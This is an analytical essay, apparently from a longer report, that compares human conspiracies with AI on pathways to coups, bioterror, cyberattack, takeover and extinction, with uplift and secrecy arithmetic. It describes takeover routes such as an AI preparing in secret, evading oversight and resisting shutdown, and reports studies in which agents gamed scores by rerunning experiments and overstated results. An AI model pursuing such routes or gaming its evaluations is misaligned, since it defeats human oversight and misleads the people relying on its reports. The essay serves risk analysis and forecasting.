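In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that Vermeer's team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team then tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change.

The nuclear war scenario did not disprove the claim. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and the team expects that some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched every warhead. Ordinary climate change would also leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles.

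Factories can make gases that warm the planet much more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling this a "true extinction threat", although RAND's researchers were unsure what AI would contribute. They also could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but they did not rule it out.

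Vermeer gives some arithmetic on disease. If a disease killed 99.99% of people, one in 10,000 would survive. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

A few thousand people might be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people, including those on remote islands and in places that had closed their borders. If it infected all but one person in a thousand and killed everyone it infected, about 8 million would survive. The RAND report points out that a small, scattered population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the survivors might still die out later.

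Vermeer concludes that each scenario would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident, but that extinction caused by AI is not an absurd idea.

### Four requirements

The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and a way to keep operating without people. The team did not apply this list to human groups. The table is an attempt to do so.

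| Requirement | Well-resourced conspiracy | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of causing extinction | Possible, but very rare | No known case |
| Control of physical systems | Could buy laboratories and factories, but not a nuclear arsenal | Some states already have all of these |
| Human help and concealment | Possible for a small group, hard for a large one | Possible for years, as Biopreparat showed |
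| Carrying on after society collapses | Only while its members and supplies lasted | The same, with larger supplies |

Human groups have the most trouble with the first and last requirements. To cause extinction, plotters would have to plan their own deaths as well as everyone else's. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which preached that the world was about to end, expected its members to survive.

An AI would not need food or air, but it would need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, all of which people now provide. According to the RAND report, if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Robots that could mine, build and repair things would remove this obstacle. They would have to be obedient and very numerous, but only as skilled as ordinary workers.

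Concealment is the requirement most likely to need superhuman skill, at least in the climate scenario. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was again making a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. A programme large enough to threaten humanity would be much harder to hide.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such dangers, replied that RAND had examined the wrong step. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country. They use enough force to convince people that resistance is pointless. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered:

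1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

Once an AI had permanent control, it could bring about extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

The reply is right that the four requirements are much less demanding if an AI can meet them one at a time. An AI that already ruled the world would not have to hide its factories or rush to build its robots. But the Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. A German army had already overrun much of the Netherlands, and the Dutch had good reason to expect more bombing. The threat was so credible that few people had to die. An AI would need an equally credible threat against the whole world, which no human group has ever had. The reply therefore moves the difficulty from killing everyone to taking control of everyone, which the RAND team did not study.

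The claim that an AI would have to aim at extinction to cause it is also open to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. It might use the land and energy that people need, or expand its industry until the waste heat made the planet unlivable. American hunters and farmers similarly wiped out the passenger pigeon without planning to. RAND's finding that extinction could not happen by accident seems sound for an AI that has to work around human governments, but not for one that has already replaced them.

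Some experts think such an outcome is likely. One, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, believes people could be more likely than not to lose all power and die out, either suddenly in an AI revolt or gradually.

The Observatory also objected that RAND had considered only known methods, whereas a superintelligence might find others. That is true, but nobody can estimate how difficult an unknown method would be, so the argument has to depend on how much greater intelligence helps in general.

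### Intelligence and power

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the best-known account of how a single AI could take over. The AI first becomes better than people at improving AI. It uses that skill to acquire others, such as strategy, hacking, persuasion and inventing new technology. It then prepares in secret and acts openly only when it is too strong to be stopped. Unlike Karnofsky's scenario, this one relies at nearly every stage on abilities no human group has.

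Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what such an AI would do. They compare it to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A person playing Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can be sure of losing.

In chess, however, both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only its king and pawns, a decent club player would beat it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this point more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that we should worry about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence is only one source of it. Like Grace, they trace people's power to the knowledge and tools that societies have accumulated. They regard AI as another of these tools and consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

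Their point about power is a strong objection to any story in which an AI starts with only its intelligence, but a weaker one if companies have already given the AI money, computers and access to millions of customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to withhold such control, particularly in work where mistakes are dangerous, and cite the decades that hospitals and courts have taken to adopt much simpler software. AI companies have been less cautious with their own research, which is where Bostrom's scenario begins.

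### An intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom expresses the speed of this process as a ratio. Let *I* be the ability of the best AI, *O* the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it, and *R* the resistance of the problem, or how much effort each further improvement takes. Then

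d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

While people do the research, *O* grows only as fast as companies can hire and train them. Once AI does the research, every improvement also increases *O*.

An example in doublings shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability takes *g* times as much research as the one before, and that it also multiplies the research AI can do by *h*. Each doubling then takes *g*/*h* times as long as the last. With *g* at 1.5 and *h* at 2, each takes three-quarters as long. If the first takes a year, the whole series adds up to

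1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4 years

In practice some resource would run out before then, but progress would be extremely fast for a while. If *g* were 2.5 instead, each doubling would take 25% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

Nobody knows *g* for AI. The closest well-studied case is computer chips. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 20 doublings, that means each was roughly 15% harder than the last. That rate would allow an explosion if AI research were similar and AI could do all of it.

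So far AI can do only some of this research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

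OpenAI followed this in November with a study of where its agents do well and badly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites very uneven figures from it. Without help, agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but agents failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model). If AI did 46% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish only 1 / (1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast, because the parts that AI cannot do would limit the pace.

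In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI agents a whole research problem instead of a defined task. The models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best method they produced achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its slower training. The models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then overstated their findings. Newer models that had probably seen the paper describing the human method still failed to match it. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe progress as exceptionally fast.

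In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent did all the engineering by itself, but it gave up its most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of its main budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agent mostly added caveats to its findings.

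The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample. The same weakness appeared in a larger test, *Into the Unknown* (2026), in which nine agents each tried to produce follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. None of the 135 results met every condition. The conditions were strict, and 128 of the results lacked required files or records, so part of the failure was poor record-keeping. But 114 also failed a research integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with six for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so this weakness may not last long.

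In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and on open-ended ones. They take the possibility of AI improving itself seriously, but think that forecasters rely too much on checkable tasks. The experiments support their view for the models available in mid-2026, but do not show that the gap is permanent. An intelligence explosion also would not require AI to be good at every kind of research, only at the kinds that improve AI.

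### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI doing what people had failed to do. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks that each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results, according to Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different checking programs. Journal reports followed, including The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification*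 (2026).

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came at the end of six months in which OpenAI's models settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and produced 706 other significant results in a single release. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

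This result looks like Grace's example of a problem slightly too hard for any number of mathematicians, since thousands had worked on the Riemann hypothesis over 167 years. But it may not be superhuman in the strict sense. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to colleagues. Mathematicians are still checking his draft. If it is correct, the problem was within human reach and the AI's only advantage was speed.

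The length of Alpöge's proof also makes it hard to tell how much of the achievement was skill and how much was quantity of work. If a person can write 100 lines of checked Lean on each of 220 working days a year, 17 million lines would take about 770 person-years, less than a tenth of what the well-resourced conspiracy has. People could have written that much if they had known what to write. It is still unclear whether the proof contains deep new ideas, because nobody can read it properly. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

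Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people took Claude's proof as a sign of approaching superintelligence. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Bostrom had used it in a 2014 thought experiment about an AI that turns the solar system into computers to find a proof. Claude did nothing of the kind, so an AI can evidently be very good at mathematics without seizing resources to do more of it. According to Williams, the proof could mean that superintelligence is close, or the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

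### From proofs to new technology

The ability to complete a very long argument without a mistake should be useful in any field where a computer can check the work. That includes parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster, and much of hacking, where an attacker soon learns whether an attempt has worked. GPT-6 Astra's success against AISI's protected network fits this pattern.

A machine, a drug or a weapon also has to work in the physical world, which gives its answers slowly. If an invention takes *n* rounds of design and testing, with *a* weeks of thought and *b* weeks of testing in each, the total time is

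*T* = *n*(*a* + *b*)

A project that needs 20 rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks of testing, takes 80 weeks. An AI that thought instantly would finish in 40 weeks, only twice as fast. To do much better, it would have to guess right more often and so need fewer rounds. If it needed only four, it would finish in eight weeks.

Much of the disagreement about superhuman technology is about how many observations a superintelligence would need. Yudkowsky believes it could learn far more from each observation than people do. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* suggests that a superintelligence might think of general relativity after seeing three frames of a video of a falling apple. It might also make things whose workings people could not follow. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who would not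 understand why the air came out cold. Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for real-world experience limits how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by crashing, and nobody can hurry a drug trial or an experiment in economic policy.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is evidence for both sides. It predicts in minutes a shape that might have taken a laboratory months or years to measure, so AI can replace many experiments. But it learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. *n* can fall sharply where people have already collected the data. A technology beyond human research would probably depend on facts that nobody has measured yet, so an AI would need laboratories and time to find them, and people might notice.

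An AI's ability to act on the internet is harder to test than its ability to write a proof, but easier to test than its ability to do laboratory work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an agent to build a simple phone app and get it published in Apple's store. It succeeded, but needed human help once, avoidably, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. Choosing what to do is harder to test. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Any plan to take over the world would require a long series of such choices, with little feedback on whether they were right until very late.

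### Persuasion

An AI that could talk anyone into anything would not need robots or new weapons, because soldiers and officials would do what it wanted. Bostrom lists social manipulation among the abilities a superintelligence might use. Without superhuman ability, Aum's leader persuaded trained scientists to make weapons for him. In 2002 Yudkowsky began a series of five text conversations in which he played an AI trying to persuade a volunteer to release it. By his account, he succeeded in three, although the volunteers had resolved not to give in. Persuading a single guard may therefore not take superhuman skill.

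In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where their persuasiveness differed. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, while tailoring its arguments to the listener made little difference. The most persuasive models also made more false statements.

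These studies mostly measured opinions, which participants could change without losing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The closest test is *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), in which Schoenegger and colleagues paid participants for correct quiz answers while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to influence them. Participants followed Claude's suggestions 68% of the time and the humans' 60%. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the humans lowered it by about 8.

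That result counts somewhat against the prediction, but the sums were small and the participants did not know which answers were wrong. An officer asked to arrest the members of parliament, by contrast, would know what the request meant. The human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than professional negotiators or cult leaders, so none of these experiments shows persuasion beyond the best human skill. All of them used models from 2025 or earlier.

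AI can also influence people without winning an argument. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back within days. Nobody has shown that the model encouraged the complaints. An AI that talks with hundreds of millions of people every week could affect politics through users' attachment to it, even if it were no more persuasive than a friend. Its influence would come from the number of people it talks to rather than from superhuman skill.

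A secret plot requires much more reliable persuasion than an election campaign. Suppose it needs the help of 50 people, and anyone who refuses will expose it. If each agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is *p*^50. Even a persuader who convinced 95% of people would succeed only 8% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, the persuader would have to convince 99.9% of people.

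## How the cases compare

At nearly every stage, superintelligent takeover needs abilities that no human group has, which is true of few other pathways. The table classifies each pathway and gives it separate rows where its class depends on the level of harm or the kind of country.

| Pathway | The most people have achieved | Binding constraint | What AI would supply | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
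| Coup, weak institutions | More than 200 successes since 1950 | Winning over enough soldiers | Little that plotters lack | Within human reach |
| Coup, established democracy | Chile in 1973 | Soldiers and officials who refuse | Replacements who obey | Needs obedient labour in quantity |
| AI-staffed coup through the state's own systems | Nobody has tried | Armies and ministries still run on people | Obedient soldiers and officials | Needs obedient labour in quantity |
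| AI-staffed coup by a secret private force | Fifty mercenaries took the Comoros | Weapons that could beat a national army | Weapons research beyond any group's, and robots | Needs superhuman skill |
| State capture | Peru, for about a decade | Secrecy | The work of some accomplices | Within human reach |
| Fraud | Wirecard, about €24 billion | Secrecy | The work of some accomplices | Within human reach |
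| Biological attack, limited | Five deaths from the anthrax letters | Practical skill | Specialist knowledge | Within human reach |
| Biological attack, mass casualties | Japan's army killed thousands in China | Practical skill, and secrecy for a private group | Specialist knowledge, but so far little hands-on skill | Within reach of a state programme; unclear for a conspiracy |
| Cyberattack, disruption | NotPetya, about $10 billion | Ordinary security | Cheaper and more frequent attacks | Within human reach |
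| Cyberattack, lasting collapse | No case | Victims repair the damage | More attacks than repair crews could handle | Probably needs obedient labour in quantity |
| Takeover by numbers | FARC held territory for about fifty years | Cooperation and secrecy among millions | Hundreds of millions of copies with one aim | Needs obedient labour in quantity |
| Gradual disempowerment | Power looms replaced handloom weavers | None, since nobody plans it | Cheaper work than people can offer | Without a plotter |
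| Takeover by a superintelligence | Nothing comparable | Skill | Better research, strategy and persuasion than any group's | Needs superhuman skill |
| Extinction while people hold power | No case | Reaching everyone without being stopped | New technology or near-perfect concealment | Probably needs superhuman skill |
| Extinction after an AI takeover | No case | Taking control first | Robots to do the work people do now | Needs obedient labour in quantity |

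The two placements marked "probably" are the least certain. A cyberattack might cause a lasting collapse through scale alone, or it might require finding new weaknesses in well-defended systems, which could take superhuman skill.

The rows also average over very different countries. *Coups and regimes*, an analysis of Powell and Thyne's data, counts 13 coup attempts each in Haiti and Venezuela since 1950, of which nine succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela. If every attempt had an even chance of success, 13 failures in a row would happen about one time in 8,000.

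### What stopped people

Few of these efforts failed for lack of money. Montesinos's bribes cost about 4% of what the well-resourced conspiracy could spend each year, and Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having a fortune. Biological weapons programmes rarely achieved the expected results "whatever the magnitude of investment", according to the publisher's description of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

What plotters lacked was cooperation, secrecy or practical skill, and these are hard to get together. A group that needs more skill or more hands has to let more people in, and each of them may talk. Grimes's formula makes the trade-off easy to see. If *N* people work for *t* years, they do *W* = *Nt* person-years of work. In the simpler version of the formula, which adds up the individual leak rates, the chance of exposure is

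1 − exp(−*pW*)

The risk of exposure therefore depends on the total person-years of work, however the group divides them between people and time. A group that accepts a 5% risk can do about 12,500 person-years of secret work at Grimes's lowest leak rate, but only about 210 at the highest. The conspiracy's 10,000 person-years are within the first limit but far over the second. A secret project the size of the Manhattan Project, at 300,000 person-years, would have a 71% chance of exposure even at the lowest rate.

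AI lets a conspiracy buy more labour without telling more people about the plot, provided the AI does not report it. AISI's successful hacking runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour. At that price, $10 billion would buy roughly 500,000 person-years of 1,800 hours each, fifty times what the conspiracy's members could do. Today's models could not do all the work a plot needs, and a commercial supplier might notice what the customer was doing. But if AI became capable and discreet enough, plotters' budgets could start to limit them, which has seldom happened before.

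### Superhuman, or only numerous

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though none of them has superhuman intelligence.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At the lower speed, a million copies would do as much thinking in nine hours as the conspiracy's members do in ten years, though Amodei notes that the physical world may slow them down.

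Part of the confusion comes from the word "superhuman". In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo proposes comparing an AI with any group of *n* people who work together on a task for a time *t*. By that test, an AI that beat 1,000 people working for ten years would be superhuman relative to the conspiracy. But the test does not distinguish an AI that wins with better ideas from one that wins only by running more copies of itself.

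Most of the abilities that AI still lacks for causing a loss of human control are not superhuman. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause such a loss. They would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real systems and resisting shutdown. Spies and criminals already do most of this. These things may be harder for an AI because its developers can read its working and test copies of it, so even surpassing humans at each might not be enough.

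### Where the pattern fails

The harm from NotPetya was limited because companies could reinstall their software, not because the team behind it lacked secrecy, skill or cooperation. The team's own government protected it. More loyal staff would have let the team attack more often, but the damage would not have lasted longer.

Some plots also need factories, which even loyal workers cannot hide. An AI-staffed coup therefore requires superhuman capability if it relies on a secret private force, but not if it uses the state's own systems.

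Obedience can also harm a plot, and a large obedient workforce helps a plotter only if it is honest with the plotter too. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a scholarly discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, mention research on the failed nuclear weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya. Scientists who feared Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi gave them unrealistic accounts of their progress. Aum's leader had the same trouble with followers who adored him. An AI that tells its owner what the owner wants to hear would mislead the owner in the same way, and so would every copy of it.

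### A state programme instead of a private group

The yardstick of $10 billion, 1,000 members and ten years is arbitrary, so it matters whether other figures would give a different sorting.

If the group had the powers of a state, the mass-casualty biological row would change most clearly, from unclear to within reach. Eden and colleagues note that the Soviet programme produced anthrax by the hundreds of tons despite rigid planning and faked results. The American programme did much less, partly because its leaders gave it low priority and kept reorganising it, so a group with state powers could succeed but might still fail.

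A human conspiracy could already carry out a coup in a younger democracy, but in older ones people's refusal to cooperate still looks like the main obstacle. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times after the events in Seoul, counted 46 attempts since 1945 by elected leaders to seize more power illegally. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Most of the leaders who failed did so because military or party elites deserted them. Chin and Wright add that such attempts typically don't happen in long-established democracies.

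Extinction might move too. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that humans "don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". That goes further than his team's findings, which expected people to survive a nuclear war. But a government would not have to hide from its own police, and some governments control far more industry than any private group could buy. Other states would still try to stop such a government, so extinction's placement is a guess under either yardstick.

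The classifications in the remaining rows do not change. Russia's cyberattacks have not caused a lasting collapse in Ukraine, and no state has hundreds of millions of people who would all follow one secret plan.

### Fewer members, or more years

The group's size affects what it can do and what it risks. The next table uses Grimes's formula with his lowest and highest leak rates.

| Group | Person-years | Exposure, lowest rate | Exposure, highest rate |
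|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people for 10 years | 10,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 100 people for 10 years | 1,000 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 people for 50 years | 50,000 | 18% | Over 99% |
| 100 people for 50 years | 5,000 | 2% | 70% |

Grimes also calculated the largest group that could keep a secret with at most a 5% chance of a leak, again at the lowest rate. The limit is 1,257 people for ten years and 251 for fifty.

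Cutting the group to 100 members changes little. Individuals or small groups have carried out fraud, limited biological attacks and disruptive cyberattacks, and a lieutenant with about 120 soldiers nearly seized power in Ghana. A group of 100 could still capture a state like Peru, where the most important bribes went to a few dozen people, though a larger state would have more people to bribe. The exception is mass-casualty biological attacks, where the answer for a private group changes from unclear to probably not because 100 members would include fewer specialists and have less experience to share.

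A fifty-year conspiracy is harder to judge because the extra time would make its members more skilled but also make the secret harder to keep. They could learn from many more failures, but most of the first members would retire or die, and their replacements would add to the number of people who knew. The formula leaves out these replacements, so the true risk of exposure is higher than the figure in the table.

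Technology and politics would also change over fifty years. Eden and colleagues point out that biologists gained a fast way to copy DNA in the 1980s and a far easier way to edit it in 2012, and ask whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about hands-on skill will hold for the newer tools. Mass-casualty biology could therefore come within a private group's reach just by the group waiting, although vaccines and disease surveillance would improve too. The figures in *Coups and regimes* work out to about one coup attempt per country every 24 years, and a democracy that looks secure now may not be in 2076. I would not put a coup in an established democracy within human reach on that basis, but my confidence in the original placement applies only to the next decade or two.

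No human conspiracy could carry out the takeover by numbers under any version of the yardstick. Even the fifty-year conspiracy would do, in total, only 1/6,000 of the work that 300 million AI copies could do in a year.

### Attempts that nobody counted

The sorting relies on known cases, and people hide both their failures and their successes. The Cline Center's coup registry had 1,000 entries in the version that ran to 2023 and now has 1,161. The increase consists of 29 successful coups, 56 failed attempts and 76 conspiracies. Other lists record only a few attempts a year for the period, so many of these failures and conspiracies are probably older events that researchers had missed. Successful coups are hard to overlook, so any events still missing are likely to be failures too, which means coups are harder than the record suggests.

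Fraud has the opposite bias, because successful frauds go undetected. Dyck and colleagues estimate that a detected fraud costs a company 25% of its share value and an undetected one 11%. With two undetected frauds for every detected one, the undetected frauds cause nearly half of the total loss. Counting them raises the estimated harm but doesn't change fraud's classification, because fraud is already in the easiest class.

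Biological attacks are more troubling because they can look like natural outbreaks. Health officials at first blamed the 1984 poisonings in Oregon on restaurant workers, and the attack came to light about a year later, when the movement's leader accused some of his followers. Other small attacks may have gone unrecognised. An unrecognised attack that killed thousands seems much less likely, and nobody could have hidden a conquest of the world.

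### Pathways that combine

Treating each row separately also makes some outcomes look more distant than they are. A conspiracy could use the proceeds of fraud to capture a government. It would then have state powers and be something like a state programme, so it may be able to cause the outcomes whose classification changes under the stronger yardstick.

Suppose that a private group has a 0.1% chance of some outcome by acting directly. If it has a 20% chance of capturing a state, and a 5% chance of the outcome once it has done so, its chance by the longer route is

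0.2 × 0.05 = 1%

That is ten times as high, even though the plan has an extra stage that will probably fail. The figures are invented, and a longer plan gives people more time and more reasons to talk. But the figures show how a pathway within human reach can matter mainly because of what it leads to.

The takeover Karnofsky describes is a combination of this kind. People have carried out most of its steps separately, but no group has combined them on the scale a takeover would require.

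The most worrying combination starts without a plotter. If firms and governments replace their staff with AI because it is cheaper, they remove the soldiers and officials who could refuse to take part in a coup. Someone who wanted to seize power would then find the hardest part of the plan, removing those people, already done.

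## Measuring how much AI adds to a threat

Sorting the pathways to catastrophe shows which ones would require AI to surpass people. But a company deciding whether to release a model, or a government deciding whether to restrict it, needs to estimate how much that particular model raises the chance of a disaster.

### The uplift formula

Take one type of actor, such as a state programme or a novice working alone. Let *p*₀ be that actor's chance of carrying out an attack with the tools already available, and *p*₁ the chance with the AI system as well. The marginal uplift is the difference:

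*u* = *p*₁ − *p*₀

The harm that the system adds also depends on how many such actors there are (*N*), what share of them try in a given year (*s*) and how many people each success kills (*D*). Summing over all types of actor gives

added harm = Σ *N* × *s* × *u* × *D*

The table applies this to two types of actor, using invented figures and assuming that each success kills 100,000 people.

| Actor | Number | Share who try each year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra deaths per year |
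|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable state | 10 | 1% | 90% | 92% | 200 |
| Novice | 20 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2,000 |

The state gains little from AI because it would probably have succeeded without it. Any one novice will still almost certainly fail with AI's help, but two novices try each year, and helping them adds ten times as many deaths as helping the states. A laboratory trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would probably not detect the improvement in novices' chances of success.

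If no human group could cause a catastrophe, *p*₀ is zero and the whole risk comes from the AI. A trial that compares people with and without AI cannot measure that risk. The group without AI always fails, and the group with AI also fails until a model is capable enough to cause the catastrophe, when the trial is too late. Testers have to measure the model's own abilities and work out the risk from those.

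We also learn little from trials about pathways that need many obedient workers, because participants can get advice from a chatbot but don't have an AI workforce to command. A trial might show whether AI helps someone plan a coup, but it wouldn't show what a ruler could do with a million AI officials.

The formula treats *s* and *D* as fixed, but AI could change both. More people might try if success looked likelier, and each success might kill more people. The full version is

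added harm = Σ *N* × (*s*₁*p*₁*D*₁ − *s*₀*p*₀*D*₀)

where the subscripts again mean with and without AI.

### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers into a formula of this kind. The study, published by the research organisation GovAI, covers one narrow threat: an individual, or a group of up to five, who deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Aum Shinrikyo's programme would be too large to count. Righetti estimates yearly deaths by multiplying six quantities:

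- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles and the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The estimates draw on past attacks, surveys and interviews with experts. Righetti then considers what would happen if AI passed two tests. The first is a trial showing that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work by ten percentage points. The second is for judges from the US national security community to rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Models from mid-2025 would probably not have passed the first test, since they made no significant difference to how well novices performed in a real laboratory.

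If AI passed both tests and nobody added new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. In another scenario, AI also makes the epidemics deadlier, and expected deaths rise to 52,000.

Righetti gives the yearly chance only for everyone together. Multiplying the central estimates shows roughly how much each group contributes.

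| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work | Would try each year, per million | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.3 | 0.12%, rising to 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.03%, rising to 0.69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 | 0.01%, rising to 0.21% |

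The groups' risks add up to 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it, close to Righetti's totals. The biologists are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model, but they account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, while the graduates account for 60% of the risk with it.

Nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption that AI would double the share of non-biologists who try. If that share stayed the same, the yearly chance would reach only about 0.7%. Righetti reasons that more people might try if they knew AI had improved their odds, which is plausible but hard to check. The baseline figures imply that only two or three people in the world make a serious attempt each year, and Righetti rates the evidence on this quantity as low.

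The effects also multiply. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Attackers' lack of persistence limits how much AI can add to a threat. Righetti estimates that of the attackers who put in a month of work, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people who would otherwise soon give up.

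### Medians, means and wide intervals

The figures in the summary table of Righetti's study are inconsistent. The table gives 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic. Multiplying that by 0.15% gives 3,750 deaths a year rather than 2,000, and by 1.05% gives 26,250 rather than 14,000.

The likely reason is the simulation behind the totals. Instead of multiplying single figures, Righetti drew a random value for each quantity, multiplied the values together and repeated this 100,000 times. Many of the quantities follow lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of very high values that pulls the mean well above the median. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic runs from 0.1 million to 10 million. A lognormal distribution with that range has

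median = √(0.1 × 10) = 1 million

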